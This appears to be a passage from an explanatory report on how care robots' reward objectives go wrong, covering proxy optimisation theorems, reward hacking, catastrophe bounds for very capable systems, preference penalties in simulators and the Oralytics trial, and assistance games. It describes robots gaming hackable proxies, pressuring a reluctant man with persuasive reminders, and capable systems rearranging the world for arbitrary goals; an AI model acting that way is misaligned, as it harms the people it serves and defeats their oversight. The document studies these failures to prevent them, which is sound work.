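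A family could apply this test without numbers by asking whether the objective omits something whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. If the singer would rather stay as he is than lose all say over his day, whatever he got in return, then an adherence score pushed to its limit would harm him. But an objective can do harm even when everything it omits could be made up for. In the invented figures, the other attributes can only just make up for the complete loss of any one, since a life with no company and 5.8 of everything else totals 17.3. Optimising doses alone still takes the man's total down to 10.

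### When a narrow objective does no harm

A narrow objective is harmless if the robot optimizes it only a little, if improving the measured attribute doesn't reduce the other attributes that matter, if those others cannot fall far, or if the gain in the measured attribute is worth more than everything lost to achieve it.

Most care robots in use today probably fall under the first of these conditions. A doll that reminds the singer about his tablets twice a day might take him from 2 to 3, leaving him a point better off. Robots that learned from rewards in people's homes could optimise harder, but they need a reliable way to score what they did. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 AI models as judges of real robots' performance, found large gaps in how well they handled different robots and scenes, and concluded that scoring is a key bottleneck for this kind of learning. The machines' weakness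 is only partly reassuring, because a company that rewrites its reminders every year to raise the adherence figure is also optimising, as hospitals did with falls.

The theorems also assume that every attribute competes for the same limited resources. That is doubtful in care, because health makes other things possible. If the diuretic keeps the man from getting breathless, it helps him climb the stairs to the rehearsal room. The example can allow for this with a different limit:

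(d − 5)² + g² + c² + a² ≤ 75

In this case, taking tablets on time frees energy for the other parts of his life until the dose score reaches 5. With the other three attributes equal to each other, his total rises from 16.1 at a dose score of 2 to 20 at 5, and peaks at 22.3 at about 9.3. If the robot keeps raising the dose score, the total falls to 13.7, with nothing left of the other three attributes. So when attributes help each other, the robot can raise the dose score much further before the total starts to fall.

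A real dose score also has a ceiling, since nobody can take more than 100 percent of their tablets on time. If 100 percent corresponds to a score of 9 in this second version, the robot never reaches the harmful range. A ceiling helps less when gaining the last few percent does the most harm. The singer, for example, loses nothing until the robot tries to secure the two doses on choir days. Minutes of use are a more worrying target than doses because they have a much higher ceiling and directly reduce the time left for everything else.

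Some attributes hardly compete. A better algorithm that detects 95 percent of falls instead of 90, with the same camera, need not reduce the resident's company or freedom. Sometimes the measured attribute deserves priority. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the value is x + 2y and the objective is y. Each unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much, so a robot that reduces x to its minimum to maximize y also maximizes the value. Someone with a transplanted kidney who takes a drug to prevent rejection may be in roughly that position.

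Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. A measure can stop being informative without doing damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a *benign* case, in which the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated at high values of the proxy, but the goal still reaches its maximum. For example, among people who take nearly all their tablets, the exact share may not predict who is healthier, but all of them are as healthy as the tablets can make them. In the *strong* case, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

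### Holding the rest steady, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave (no increasing returns) and C is convex (no decreasing costs).

One remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the objective scores the mentioned attributes as the person would with everything else fixed, each gain in the robot's score is an equal gain for the person. From (2, 5, 5, 5), the robot can raise the dose score only to 5, which gives the man the best possible total of 20. This is partly luck, because the other three attributes were already at 5. From (2, 7, 5, 3), which also totals 17, the robot can raise the dose score only to 4.1, and his total is 19.1.

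The robot must keep many things steady without having been told about them, which is difficult. Researchers have tried to solve this by penalising any change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version of this penalty to remain hard to build. Even a perfect version has a drawback in care, because a robot that avoids changing how much company a lonely man has also keeps him lonely.

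The other remedy is to let the man review how things stand at regular intervals and keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. A new objective could come from him or from methods that learn it from his choices. Reviews alone are not enough, because a robot could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a trivial gain before the first review. With the worst such robot, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers the unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the mentioned ones.

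The person must then decide which attributes to mention, and the guide is their sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the value gained per unit of the limit when that attribute rises slightly. If the robot's objective includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and no excluded attribute ties with the lowest of them, then near the present situation every gain in the robot's score is also a gain for the person (Theorem 3 in the paper).

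In the singer's first example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 ÷ (2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.25 for doses and 0.10 for the others, so doses are the right thing to ask for. At a dose score of 5, all four are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. If he does not check until the score is 8, the sensitivity of doses has fallen to 0.06 and the others have risen to 0.14, so his next objective should be company, getting out or a say over his day. The reviews have to be frequent relative to how fast the robot works, and the robot must not obstruct them.

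Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible situation. At each review, the person names the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot trades one against the other while holding the rest steady. From (2, 7, 5, 3), it would bring doses and getting out to 5.7 each, for a total of 19.5. After the next review, it would trade his say over the day, still at 3, against one of those two, and the total would reach 19.9.

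Neth replies that this procedure requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on the person's total value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule, which is to run the robot, stop it if the person's life as a whole is getting worse, and then try a better objective. The person needs to know only whether their life is getting better or worse. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it limits the loss.

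It can be hard to tell even whether the robot is making a person's life better or worse, as Neth acknowledges, because effects may be delayed and other things also change. Both problems are common in old age. The singer's life may get worse because his heart is failing, even though the robot is helping him. If he leaves the choir, he may not miss it until the winter, when nobody calls him.

### Hackable proxies

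Theorems 1 and 2 describe where optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look at the way there, and ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

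J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy then favours π although π′ is truly better. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The share of tablets taken on time is a hackable measure for the singer's robot. The robot scores higher by pressing him to take every tablet at eight than by leaving him alone on choir days, even though leaving him alone on those days suits him better.

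A proxy can omit something that matters and still be unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse result above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. An objective that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. An objective that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, the omission is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that is counted.

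Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same value. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. The robot can vary those frequencies by tiny amounts, so in every other case, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

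By contrast, a finite set of policies always has a useful proxy that is simpler or finer than the true reward and still unhackable. This favours robots with few options. Designers can compare the options one by one if a reminder robot can only chime once, chime twice or stay silent, but not if it composes its own arguments with a language model.

Hackability is a strict test, and Skalse and colleagues stress that failing it does not mean hacking will happen. Training may never produce the bad policy, and the definition counts a trivial loss the same as a serious one.

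### Very capable systems

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about a person's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely pursue it. They study objectives that people fix in advance and that score only outcomes, whatever actions led to them.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. V₀ is the best average result from a policy chosen without knowing the world or the person's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there. V̄ is the best average result from a system that knows its environment and maximises an objective chosen without knowing the world or the person's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. In the cases they consider, V̄ is far below V₀, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange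 the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

They prove that an objective can keep the average result at or above V† only if

information in the objective ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the best chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how different two probabilities are. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula includes the factor 1 ÷ p because most particular outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

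The bound can be large or small. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large figure by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the objective must cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The system has to know its environment and maximise its objective exactly. What the person values must be independent of what is attainable. The value of each outcome must also be independent of the values of all the others, so that learning that one is bad gives no information about the rest. This last condition fails in a home, where a man who hates nagging at breakfast will very likely hate it at lunch. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical value,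 but the values of different groups must still be independent of each other.

Another result in the paper matters more for today's care robots. However little information designers can supply, some objective combined with some limit on optimisation does better than V₀, as long as the ignorant policies are not all equally good. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It supports building modest robots with crude objectives, though it does not specify where the limit lies. The paper leaves open whether continual correction by the person would avert catastrophe, and when a system that stops learning after training is safe.

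### Objectives that mention more

Adding to an incomplete objective can go wrong if the additions are things that people want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), written a year earlier by the same three researchers, examines this mistake with the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes that she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

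The model has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. The system can reach the goal only through the means, and after each visit to the goal it spends a long time in the ordinary state. If M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, a system that keeps returning to the goal earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer then adds a bonus to the means, so that it scores 5 instead of −1, staying there forever scores 5 per step, while going round the loop scores about 1.03. The system therefore stays at the means, where the true result is −1 per step, the worst possible.

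In care, the means might be dull leg exercises a woman does so that she can visit her sister every few months. A robot that gets points for exercise would score more by keeping her exercising on the day of the trip. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the end is rare and the means is unpleasant and easy to repeat.

An objective can also include everything the person values and still weigh it wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their results depend on the frontier, the set of situations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible situations are bounded, some objective of this kind drives the person's value to η or below exactly when some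 point on the frontier is worth η or less to the person. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the system serves as many meals as it can to customers who are not satisfied at all. Cross and colleagues show that such objectives exist but make no claim about how likely designers are to choose one.

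For the singer, a designer might list all four attributes and give doses extra weight w:

objective = w × d + g + c + a

Under the original limit, his total rises from 17 to 18.9 with a weight of 2 and to 17.3 with a weight of 3, but falls to 15.1 with a weight of 5. He ends up worse off than he started once the weight exceeds about 3.2. The designer could not find this threshold by watching the robot's score, which goes up in every case.

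## Adding the person's preferences to the reward

The simplest remedy for a narrow objective is a preference term, a part of the reward function that scores how well the robot's behaviour fits what the person likes. A feeding robot with such a term earns points for getting soup into a woman's mouth and loses points for spilling it on her. Simulated robots do become gentler this way. But the preferences researchers have written into these rewards concern how a robot handles a task, and the choir singer's objection to his eight o'clock tablet is not about that. A designer also has to decide how much weight to give each preference relative to the task.

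### Seven penalties in Assistive Gym

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, presented a free physics simulator in which robot arms practise six care tasks on a model of a human body. They scratch an itch, wash an arm, give a drink, feed, pull on the sleeve of a hospital gown, and lift an arm that hangs off the bed. The simulated person has a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. Ten times a second, the robot receives

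reward = task reward + preference reward

preference reward = −(α₁ω₁C₁ + α₂ω₂C₂ + … + α₇ω₇C₇)

Each C is a cost and each ω is its weight. Each α is 1 if the cost applies to the current task and 0 if it doesn't.

| Cost | What the robot loses points for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Moving its hand or hands fast | 0.25 |
| C₂ | Pressing on the body away from the target, such as the cheek instead of the mouth | 0.01 |
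| C₃ | Pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target (roughly the weight of a litre of water) | 0.05 |
| C₄ | Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| C₅ | Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| C₆ | Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| C₇ | High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Pressure has its own term because a robot sometimes needs a lot of force, for instance to lift an arm, and can spread that force over a large area of skin. The terms are weighted so that one unit of spilling lowers the reward as much as 20 units of excessive force near the target, or 100 units of force elsewhere. Erickson and colleagues offer these weights as a baseline and use them for every simulated person.

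The researchers trained four commercial robots on each task with a standard reinforcement learning method, for 50,000 attempts of 20 seconds each. When the person held still, the best robot succeeded in 88 percent of trials for feeding, 72 percent for drinking and 54 percent for scratching, but only 26 percent for dressing, 24 percent for washing and 8 percent for arm lifting. The arm-lifting robots often used the thin edge of their tool, which pressed hard on the person. They did this despite losing many points for it, because a penalty only lowers an action's score and training had not produced a better way to lift the arm.

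In the other five tasks, success rose by 30 percentage points on average when the simulated person could move and help, for example by turning an arm so that the robot could reach an itch. Erickson and colleagues trained this person with the same reward as the robot, so she learns to help with whatever the robot is doing and never learns to turn her head away when she has had enough soup.

### When people's weights differ

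People would weigh the penalties differently, and a robot would not know their weights in advance. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) studied this in Assistive Gym in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*. They kept three of the seven penalties (force away from the target, excessive force, and spills) and gave simulated users very different weights. For one user, a unit of excessive force is as bad as five units of spilt food. For another, who hates mess and hardly notices force, a unit of spilt food is as bad as 2,000 units of excessive force.

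Qin and colleagues compared an ordinary robot, which receives only the task reward, with one that also predicts how the person will move and estimates the person's preference weights from their interactions. The figures below are averages over four users in the feeding task.

| Robot | Success | Total score for the person | Points lost to spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 98.8% | 109.1 | 2.7 |
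| Also predicts movement | 98.8% | 118.2 | 2.9 |
| Also predicts movement and estimates weights | 100% | 118.7 | 0.7 |

Estimating the person's weights raised the total score by less than half a point but cut the loss from spills by three quarters. Most of the total comes from completing the task, so a large change in how the meal feels hardly affects it. Comparing these robots by total score alone would therefore make knowing the person's weights seem barely useful. Excessive force also fell, but the paper gives two different figures for the task-only robot (4.6 and 18.6 points lost, against 0.3 for the full method), so the size of the drop is unclear.

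The full method also helped with the task itself, raising the success rate in bed bathing from 15 to 60 percent. All the users were simulated, which Qin and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Preferred ranges in Assistax

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) built *Assistax*, a much faster simulator similar to Assistive Gym. It replaces the drinking task with tooth brushing and leaves out dressing. A training run that would take about eight hours in Assistive Gym takes about 20 minutes in Assistax, so the team could train 630 simulated partners for each task, with different preferences and disabilities.

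Each partner has a preferred range for the robot's speed and another for the force of its touch. A speed or force x earns

fit = 1 if x lies within the range, and exp(−(x − c)² ÷ 2h²) if it doesn't

where c is the middle of the range and h is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. A touch of 3 newtons earns full marks, one of 4.5 newtons earns 14 percent and one of 5 newtons earns 4 percent. The robot also loses points for each new contact after the initial one, which discourages it from poking at someone when it could keep a steady touch.

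A partner's weights determine how a fixed budget of preference points, B, divides between the terms:

points for force = B × (weight of force ÷ sum of the weights) × fit

The sum also includes speed and a term for efficient movement. The total weight on the preference terms is fixed so that they cannot overwhelm the task. As a result, someone who cares ten times as much about everything gets the same points for speed and force as someone who barely cares, unless the designer changes a separate overall multiplier. The weights show which preference matters more to the person, but not whether any of them matters more than completing the task.

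Hinckeldey and colleagues describe the budget for preferences as 40 to 50 percent of the highest attainable reward. In their list of maximum scores, preferences make up 50 percent of the total for scratching and bathing but about 29 percent for the other three tasks, where the preference points equal 40 percent of the task points, not of the total.

When robot and partner trained together, teams did about equally well with and without preference terms in the reward, once the researchers put the scores on a common scale. Robots had more difficulty with partners they had not trained with. In one experiment, they trained with only the five partners who cared most about speed, then worked with the remaining 625. They scored significantly lower with the new partners, and almost all of the gap came from preference points. The researchers chose those five to make the test difficult, and the gap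 shrank considerably when robots trained with more partners or with a random selection.

In Assistax, the robot's input includes its partner's preferred ranges and weights. The robots that failed with unfamiliar partners had therefore received those partners' preferences, but they had never trained with partners who had such preferences. A care robot that lets users enter their preferences in a settings menu could have the same trouble if its makers had trained it on a narrow group of users.

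### Gentle handling at the wrong time

All these terms measure how the robot carries out a task, not whether the person wants it done now or how it affects the rest of their day. A robot could feed a man flawlessly while his daughter waits on the phone. Since an attempt in Assistive Gym lasts 20 seconds, the score can't reflect anything he misses later.

In Assistax, the preference terms even count against leaving someone alone. With the default ranges, a robot that stands still and touches nobody earns only 4 percent of the available points for speed and force, because zero is outside both ranges. It is as far outside the force range as a touch of 5 newtons. So if someone doesn't want his arm scratched at all, the formula scores leaving him alone like scratching him badly. In Assistive Gym, by contrast, a robot that keeps still and keeps its distance avoids all seven penalties, though it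 also earns nothing for the task.

The omission does little harm if the person starts the task. A woman who asks a robot to scratch her arm has already decided that she wants it done, so the robot only has to get the force and speed right. Simulators built to teach robots physical skills can reasonably leave that decision out. The omission becomes a problem when the robot chooses when to act, as a reminder robot does.

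The singer's robot could have preference terms like these too. It might earn points for speaking softly, keeping its message short and bringing a glass of water without spilling it. On a choir morning, it could earn all these points even if the water later made him leave the rehearsal to look for a toilet.

### How many reminders a dose is worth

A designer might try to protect him by charging the robot for nagging. Suppose that he has refused the eight o'clock tablet. A dose taken scores 1, each reminder after a refusal costs w, and a further reminder works with a chance of 0.3. Then

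expected gain from one more reminder = 0.3 × 1 − w

The robot goes on reminding him as long as 0.3 is greater than w.

| Score for a dose | Cost of a reminder | Expected gain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | Reminds him again |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Stops |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | Reminds him again |

The robot's behavior depends only on the ratio between the penalty for a reminder and the score for a dose. If one engineer doubles the penalty to protect the man, and another later doubles the score because a hospital has complained about missed tablets, the robot behaves exactly as it did at the start. Anyone who inspects the reward will still find the term for his preferences, but it no longer changes what the robot does.

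With a penalty of 0.2 per reminder, the robot also always gains by reminding him again. Past reminders don't affect the calculation, so the result is the same after the tenth refusal as after the first. If the chance stays at 0.3, then on about one choir morning in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17) he refuses five more reminders and gets a sixth. A penalty that rises with each reminder would fix this. If the penalties are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, the robot gains nothing from a third reminder and can stop after two. If the dose is worth 2, it can stop after five.

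The robot can also learn to raise its chance of success. If mentioning the man's daughter raises it from 0.3 to 0.5, a penalty of 0.4 is no longer enough to stop the robot from reminding him. The penalty therefore gives the least protection where the robot is most persuasive. It also protects people unequally, because a man who gives in easily will get more reminders than a stubborn man who dislikes them just as much.

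The largest error is in what the cost measures. It covers the annoyance of hearing a reminder, but on a choir day the man loses far more if the reminder works. Say that taking the tablet at eight costs him 1.5 on those days, in the same units. With w at 0.2, one more reminder is worth

0.3 × (1 − 1.5) − 0.2 = −0.35

to him, while the robot's own calculation gives +0.1. Raising w to 0.4 would silence the robot on choir days, but also on mornings when he says no because he is half asleep and another reminder would do him good. To get both kinds of morning right, the designer needs a different value for a dose on choir days, which means finding out about the choir.

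### Burden penalties in the Oralytics trial

Oralytics is a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush. It is not a robot, but its algorithm has to make much the same choice as the singer's, and real patients have used it. Twice a day the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt that encourages the person to look after their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they built a penalty for burden into its reward:

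reward = Q − C

Q is the number of seconds the person brushes, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is zero if the algorithm sends no prompt. If it sends one, C is the sum of two charges:

- ξ₁, if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and has received prompts more than about 50 percent of the time
- ξ₂, if the person has received prompts more than about 80 percent of the time, however well they brush

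"Recently" means the past week, with the latest days counting most. The team planned to set both penalties at 100, so one prompt too many would lower the reward as much as losing 100 seconds of good brushing. This is a heavy penalty, since dentists recommend 120 seconds per session. Below the thresholds, a prompt doesn't lower the reward.

The researchers added the penalty because people who get too many prompts stop responding to them. The whole design still aimed at better brushing, and the researchers set the penalty's two parts at the sizes that gave the best brushing in simulated trials. Setting both parts to zero gave the worst results in every version of the simulation. This is limited evidence for the penalty, because the simulated users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that trigger it. The simulation was based on earlier data from 13 people who had received no prompts,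 so the researchers had to assume how prompts would make people less responsive.

In simulations where the researchers assumed that excess prompts made people only slightly less responsive, the best value for ξ₁ was zero. The penalty for bothering good brushers was therefore worth having only if bothering them led to worse brushing later. A man who finds the prompts maddening but keeps brushing would not count as burdened. Oralytics treats the person's comfort as a means to the health measure, whereas a full preference term would give it some weight of its own.

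*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the algorithm was put into use. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles took part for 70 days each. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven, leaving 72 for analysis.

The algorithm learned to tell some useful prompts from useless ones. Prompts helped in the evening when the person had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning when the person already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received prompts nearly half the time and had opened the app. To check for luck, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in the situation under study. The real results stood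 out from the simulated ones in both cases. An apparent benefit from morning prompts to poor brushers was probably chance. The paper does not cover whether prompts improved brushing overall, which the team left to a separate analysis.

The algorithm did not learn individual dislikes. With only 140 decisions per person, the team used a single model for everyone, which gave slightly better brushing in simulation than separate models did (69.7 seconds on average, compared with 69.4). Two people with the same recent brushing, prompts and app use had the same chance of a prompt at a given time of day, even if one enjoyed the prompts and the other hated them.

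The penalty also had no term for bad timing, which was common. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app relied on those times for all 70 days. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed data from 69 participants and split each day into a morning and an evening period. The app sent prompts in 34.3 percent of these periods, well below the level at which the penalty for excess would usually apply. But in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 periods with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

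The fixed times fell within the three hours before brushing in 43 percent of the periods in which people brushed. A simple model that kept updating its estimate of when each person brushes would have raised this to 54 percent. Gullapalli and colleagues are now using adaptive timing in a new randomised trial, and early results also favour it. They could find and correct the timing problem because the toothbrush records when people brush. The singer's pill box records when he opens it, but no device in his home records when he has to leave for rehearsal.

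The Oralytics team used monitoring as well as the penalty to prevent nagging. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff checked every day how many prompts each participant had received, and alerted the engineers if the number was above an upper limit or below a lower one. The software also ran its own check. The team set the lower limit because too few prompts would weaken the treatment. For statistical reasons, the team also always kept the probability of a prompt above zero, so participants kept getting some prompts even where the algorithm had learned that prompts didn't help.

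Raising the value of the health measure weakens a penalty but not an upper limit. If the singer's robot may repeat a reminder only once, it stops after one repeat whether a dose scores 1, 2 or 100. A designer could go further and treat the singer's refusal as a limit instead of a penalty. A cap on reminders is cruder, since it allows the same single repeat on a choir day as on any other, but nobody has to put a number on his patience.

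## Learning what the person wants

Designers rarely meet the people who use their robots, so they are unlikely to hear about the singer's choir, but the robot is with him every day. Researchers have therefore tried to let robots estimate a person's objective from what the person does and says. People can show the robot what to do, rank things it has done, push it when it goes wrong, or tell it what they want.

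Researchers call learning from demonstrations *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour, while the inverse starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a woman always steers her cup around the rug, she probably cares about keeping the rug dry. With rankings, the robot performs the movements and she only says which one she liked best. She can also correct the robot by pushing it. If she presses its arm away from her face, the robot treats the new path as better than the old one.

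*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses a framework that treats all of these as choices. The person picks one option from a *choice set*, which is everything she could have done or said, and the robot calculates which objectives would make that pick likely.

### From a ranking to an estimate

Suppose a robot arm brings a spoon to a woman's mouth in three ways. The robot initially assigns a 50 percent probability to each of two explanations of her preference, speed and gentleness.

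| Movement | Score if she values speed | Score if she values gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 2 |

She ranks them slow, steady, quick. The usual formula treats a ranking as a series of picks and allows for slips:

chance of picking an option = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the options left

If she values gentleness, the chance that she picks slow first is e² ÷ (e² + e + 1) = 0.67. The chance that she then picks steady over quick is e ÷ (e + 1) = 0.73. Multiplied together, these give 0.49 for the whole ranking. If she values speed, the same steps give 0.09 × 0.27 = 0.024. Bayes' rule then combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

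new probability of gentleness = (0.5 × 0.49) ÷ (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.024) = 0.95

Had she ranked them slow, quick, steady, which fits neither explanation well, the result would have been 73 percent.

The robot can assign probability only to the explanations its designers listed. If she put the slow spoon first for a reason they left out, such as that she was still swallowing or didn't want to eat yet, the robot would still end up 95 percent sure that she values gentleness.

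### The work of teaching a robot

When a robot learns from a person's rankings, the options that teach it most can discourage the person. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, compared three ways of choosing which options to show. One shows the most informative options, another shows options close to those the person has already liked, and their own method combines the two. With simulated users and eight features to learn, the informative and combined methods learned preferences about equally well. But the informative method's options averaged about zero in quality on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.75 for the combined method.

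In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain why a robot's suggestions reflect a person's taste less as its estimate of that taste improves. The most informative question asks the person to choose between options that the robot's current estimate rates equally. As the estimate approaches the truth, these become options that do little for the person.

In the 2024 study, 14 people aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small robot called Blossom to gesture happiness, sadness and anger. They spent five minutes with each method on each robot, then rated how much the robot had adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8. The combined method scored 5.2, the one that stays close to past favourites 4.7, and the informative one 4.5. The differences are modest, and none of the participants was recruited as a care user. These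 ratings still matter, because someone who sees no progress may well stop teaching the robot.

Comparisons are also tiring for people with severe disabilities. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The participants watched videos of the robot and tried three ways of answering. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method, choosing between pairs of settings, required 153 comparisons, and people had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. Free comments were less of a burden than pairs on every scale. They took longer than the questionnaire but were less mentally and physically demanding.

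A language model turned the comments into rules, such as a default distance and a larger distance for approaches from the side. It produced ten versions, and a second model checked them for logical errors. Occupational therapists confirmed that the resulting rules were safe and matched what people wanted.

### Assistance games

With any of these methods, a robot could finish learning and then pursue its estimate of what the person wants without checking it again. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can do well only by inferring and serving the person's objective, so it has a reason to keep checking its estimate.

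Suppose the singer's robot estimates a 70 percent chance that he wants his tablet now. Handing it to him is worth 1 if he wants it and −2 if he doesn't. Asking him first subtracts 0.1, and if he says no, the robot waits, which is worth 0.

hand it over without asking: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1

ask first: 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6

With these numbers, the robot keeps asking the person what they want until it is 95 percent sure, then stops. A robot that becomes sure too easily therefore has no reason to keep asking.

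Watching the person is not enough if the robot reads her actions too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with building blocks, but their numbers also fit a breakfast. A woman and her robot make one item each. She wants either two slices of toast, or one slice and a bowl of porridge. She goes first and makes toast. Someone who wants two slices has to start that way, while someone who wants one of each could start with either, so the robot assumes a 50 percent chance of toast. If b is its initial probability that she wants two slices, then

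new probability = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ 2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If the probability starts at 20 percent, it rises only to 33 percent, so the robot makes porridge. If she starts with porridge, the robot makes toast. She gets both toast and porridge whatever she does, as long as b is below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative is a robot that assumes she picks her first move as a signal. Someone who wanted one of each would start with porridge, which nobody could misread, so the robot takes toast to mean two slices. For an ideally rational person, the probability then rises to 100 percent, whatever it was before. But a woman who wants one of each and makes toast first out of habit gets two slices. She can correct this by starting with porridge the next day, whereas nothing she does changes what the literal robot makes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this control is valuable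 even when the robot's assumption about her is wrong. Their proof covers games in which signalling has no downside for the person, and they tested the approach only in simulation.

Other recent work studies larger or repeated games. Earlier studies had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons in a small grid, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact many times. Over T rounds, the pair achieves at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have achieved, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. They also prove that guaranteeing more than 63 percent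 is computationally intractable. Their guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which would be hard for anyone and impossible for many people who need care.

### A weak arm and a cup

A care robot can become sure of the wrong thing if it misjudges what the person was able to do. Suppose a man with a weak arm wants a robot to bring a cup to his mouth, 30 centimetres above the table. He lifts the cup to show it what he means, but his arm gives out at 10 centimetres. The robot has two explanations, that he wants the cup high or that he wants it low, and starts with 50 percent on each. Every 10 centimetres adds a point under the first explanation and subtracts one under the second. The formula from the spoon example gives these results:

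| Heights the robot assumes he could have chosen | Probability that he wants the cup high, after one lift | After three lifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 or 30 cm | 27% | 5% |
| 10, 20 or 30 cm | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 or 10 cm (the truth) | 73% | 95% |
| 10 cm only | 50% | 50% |

He does the same thing in every row. If the robot assumes that he could have reached his mouth, it mistakes his weakness for a preference, and each further attempt makes the error worse.

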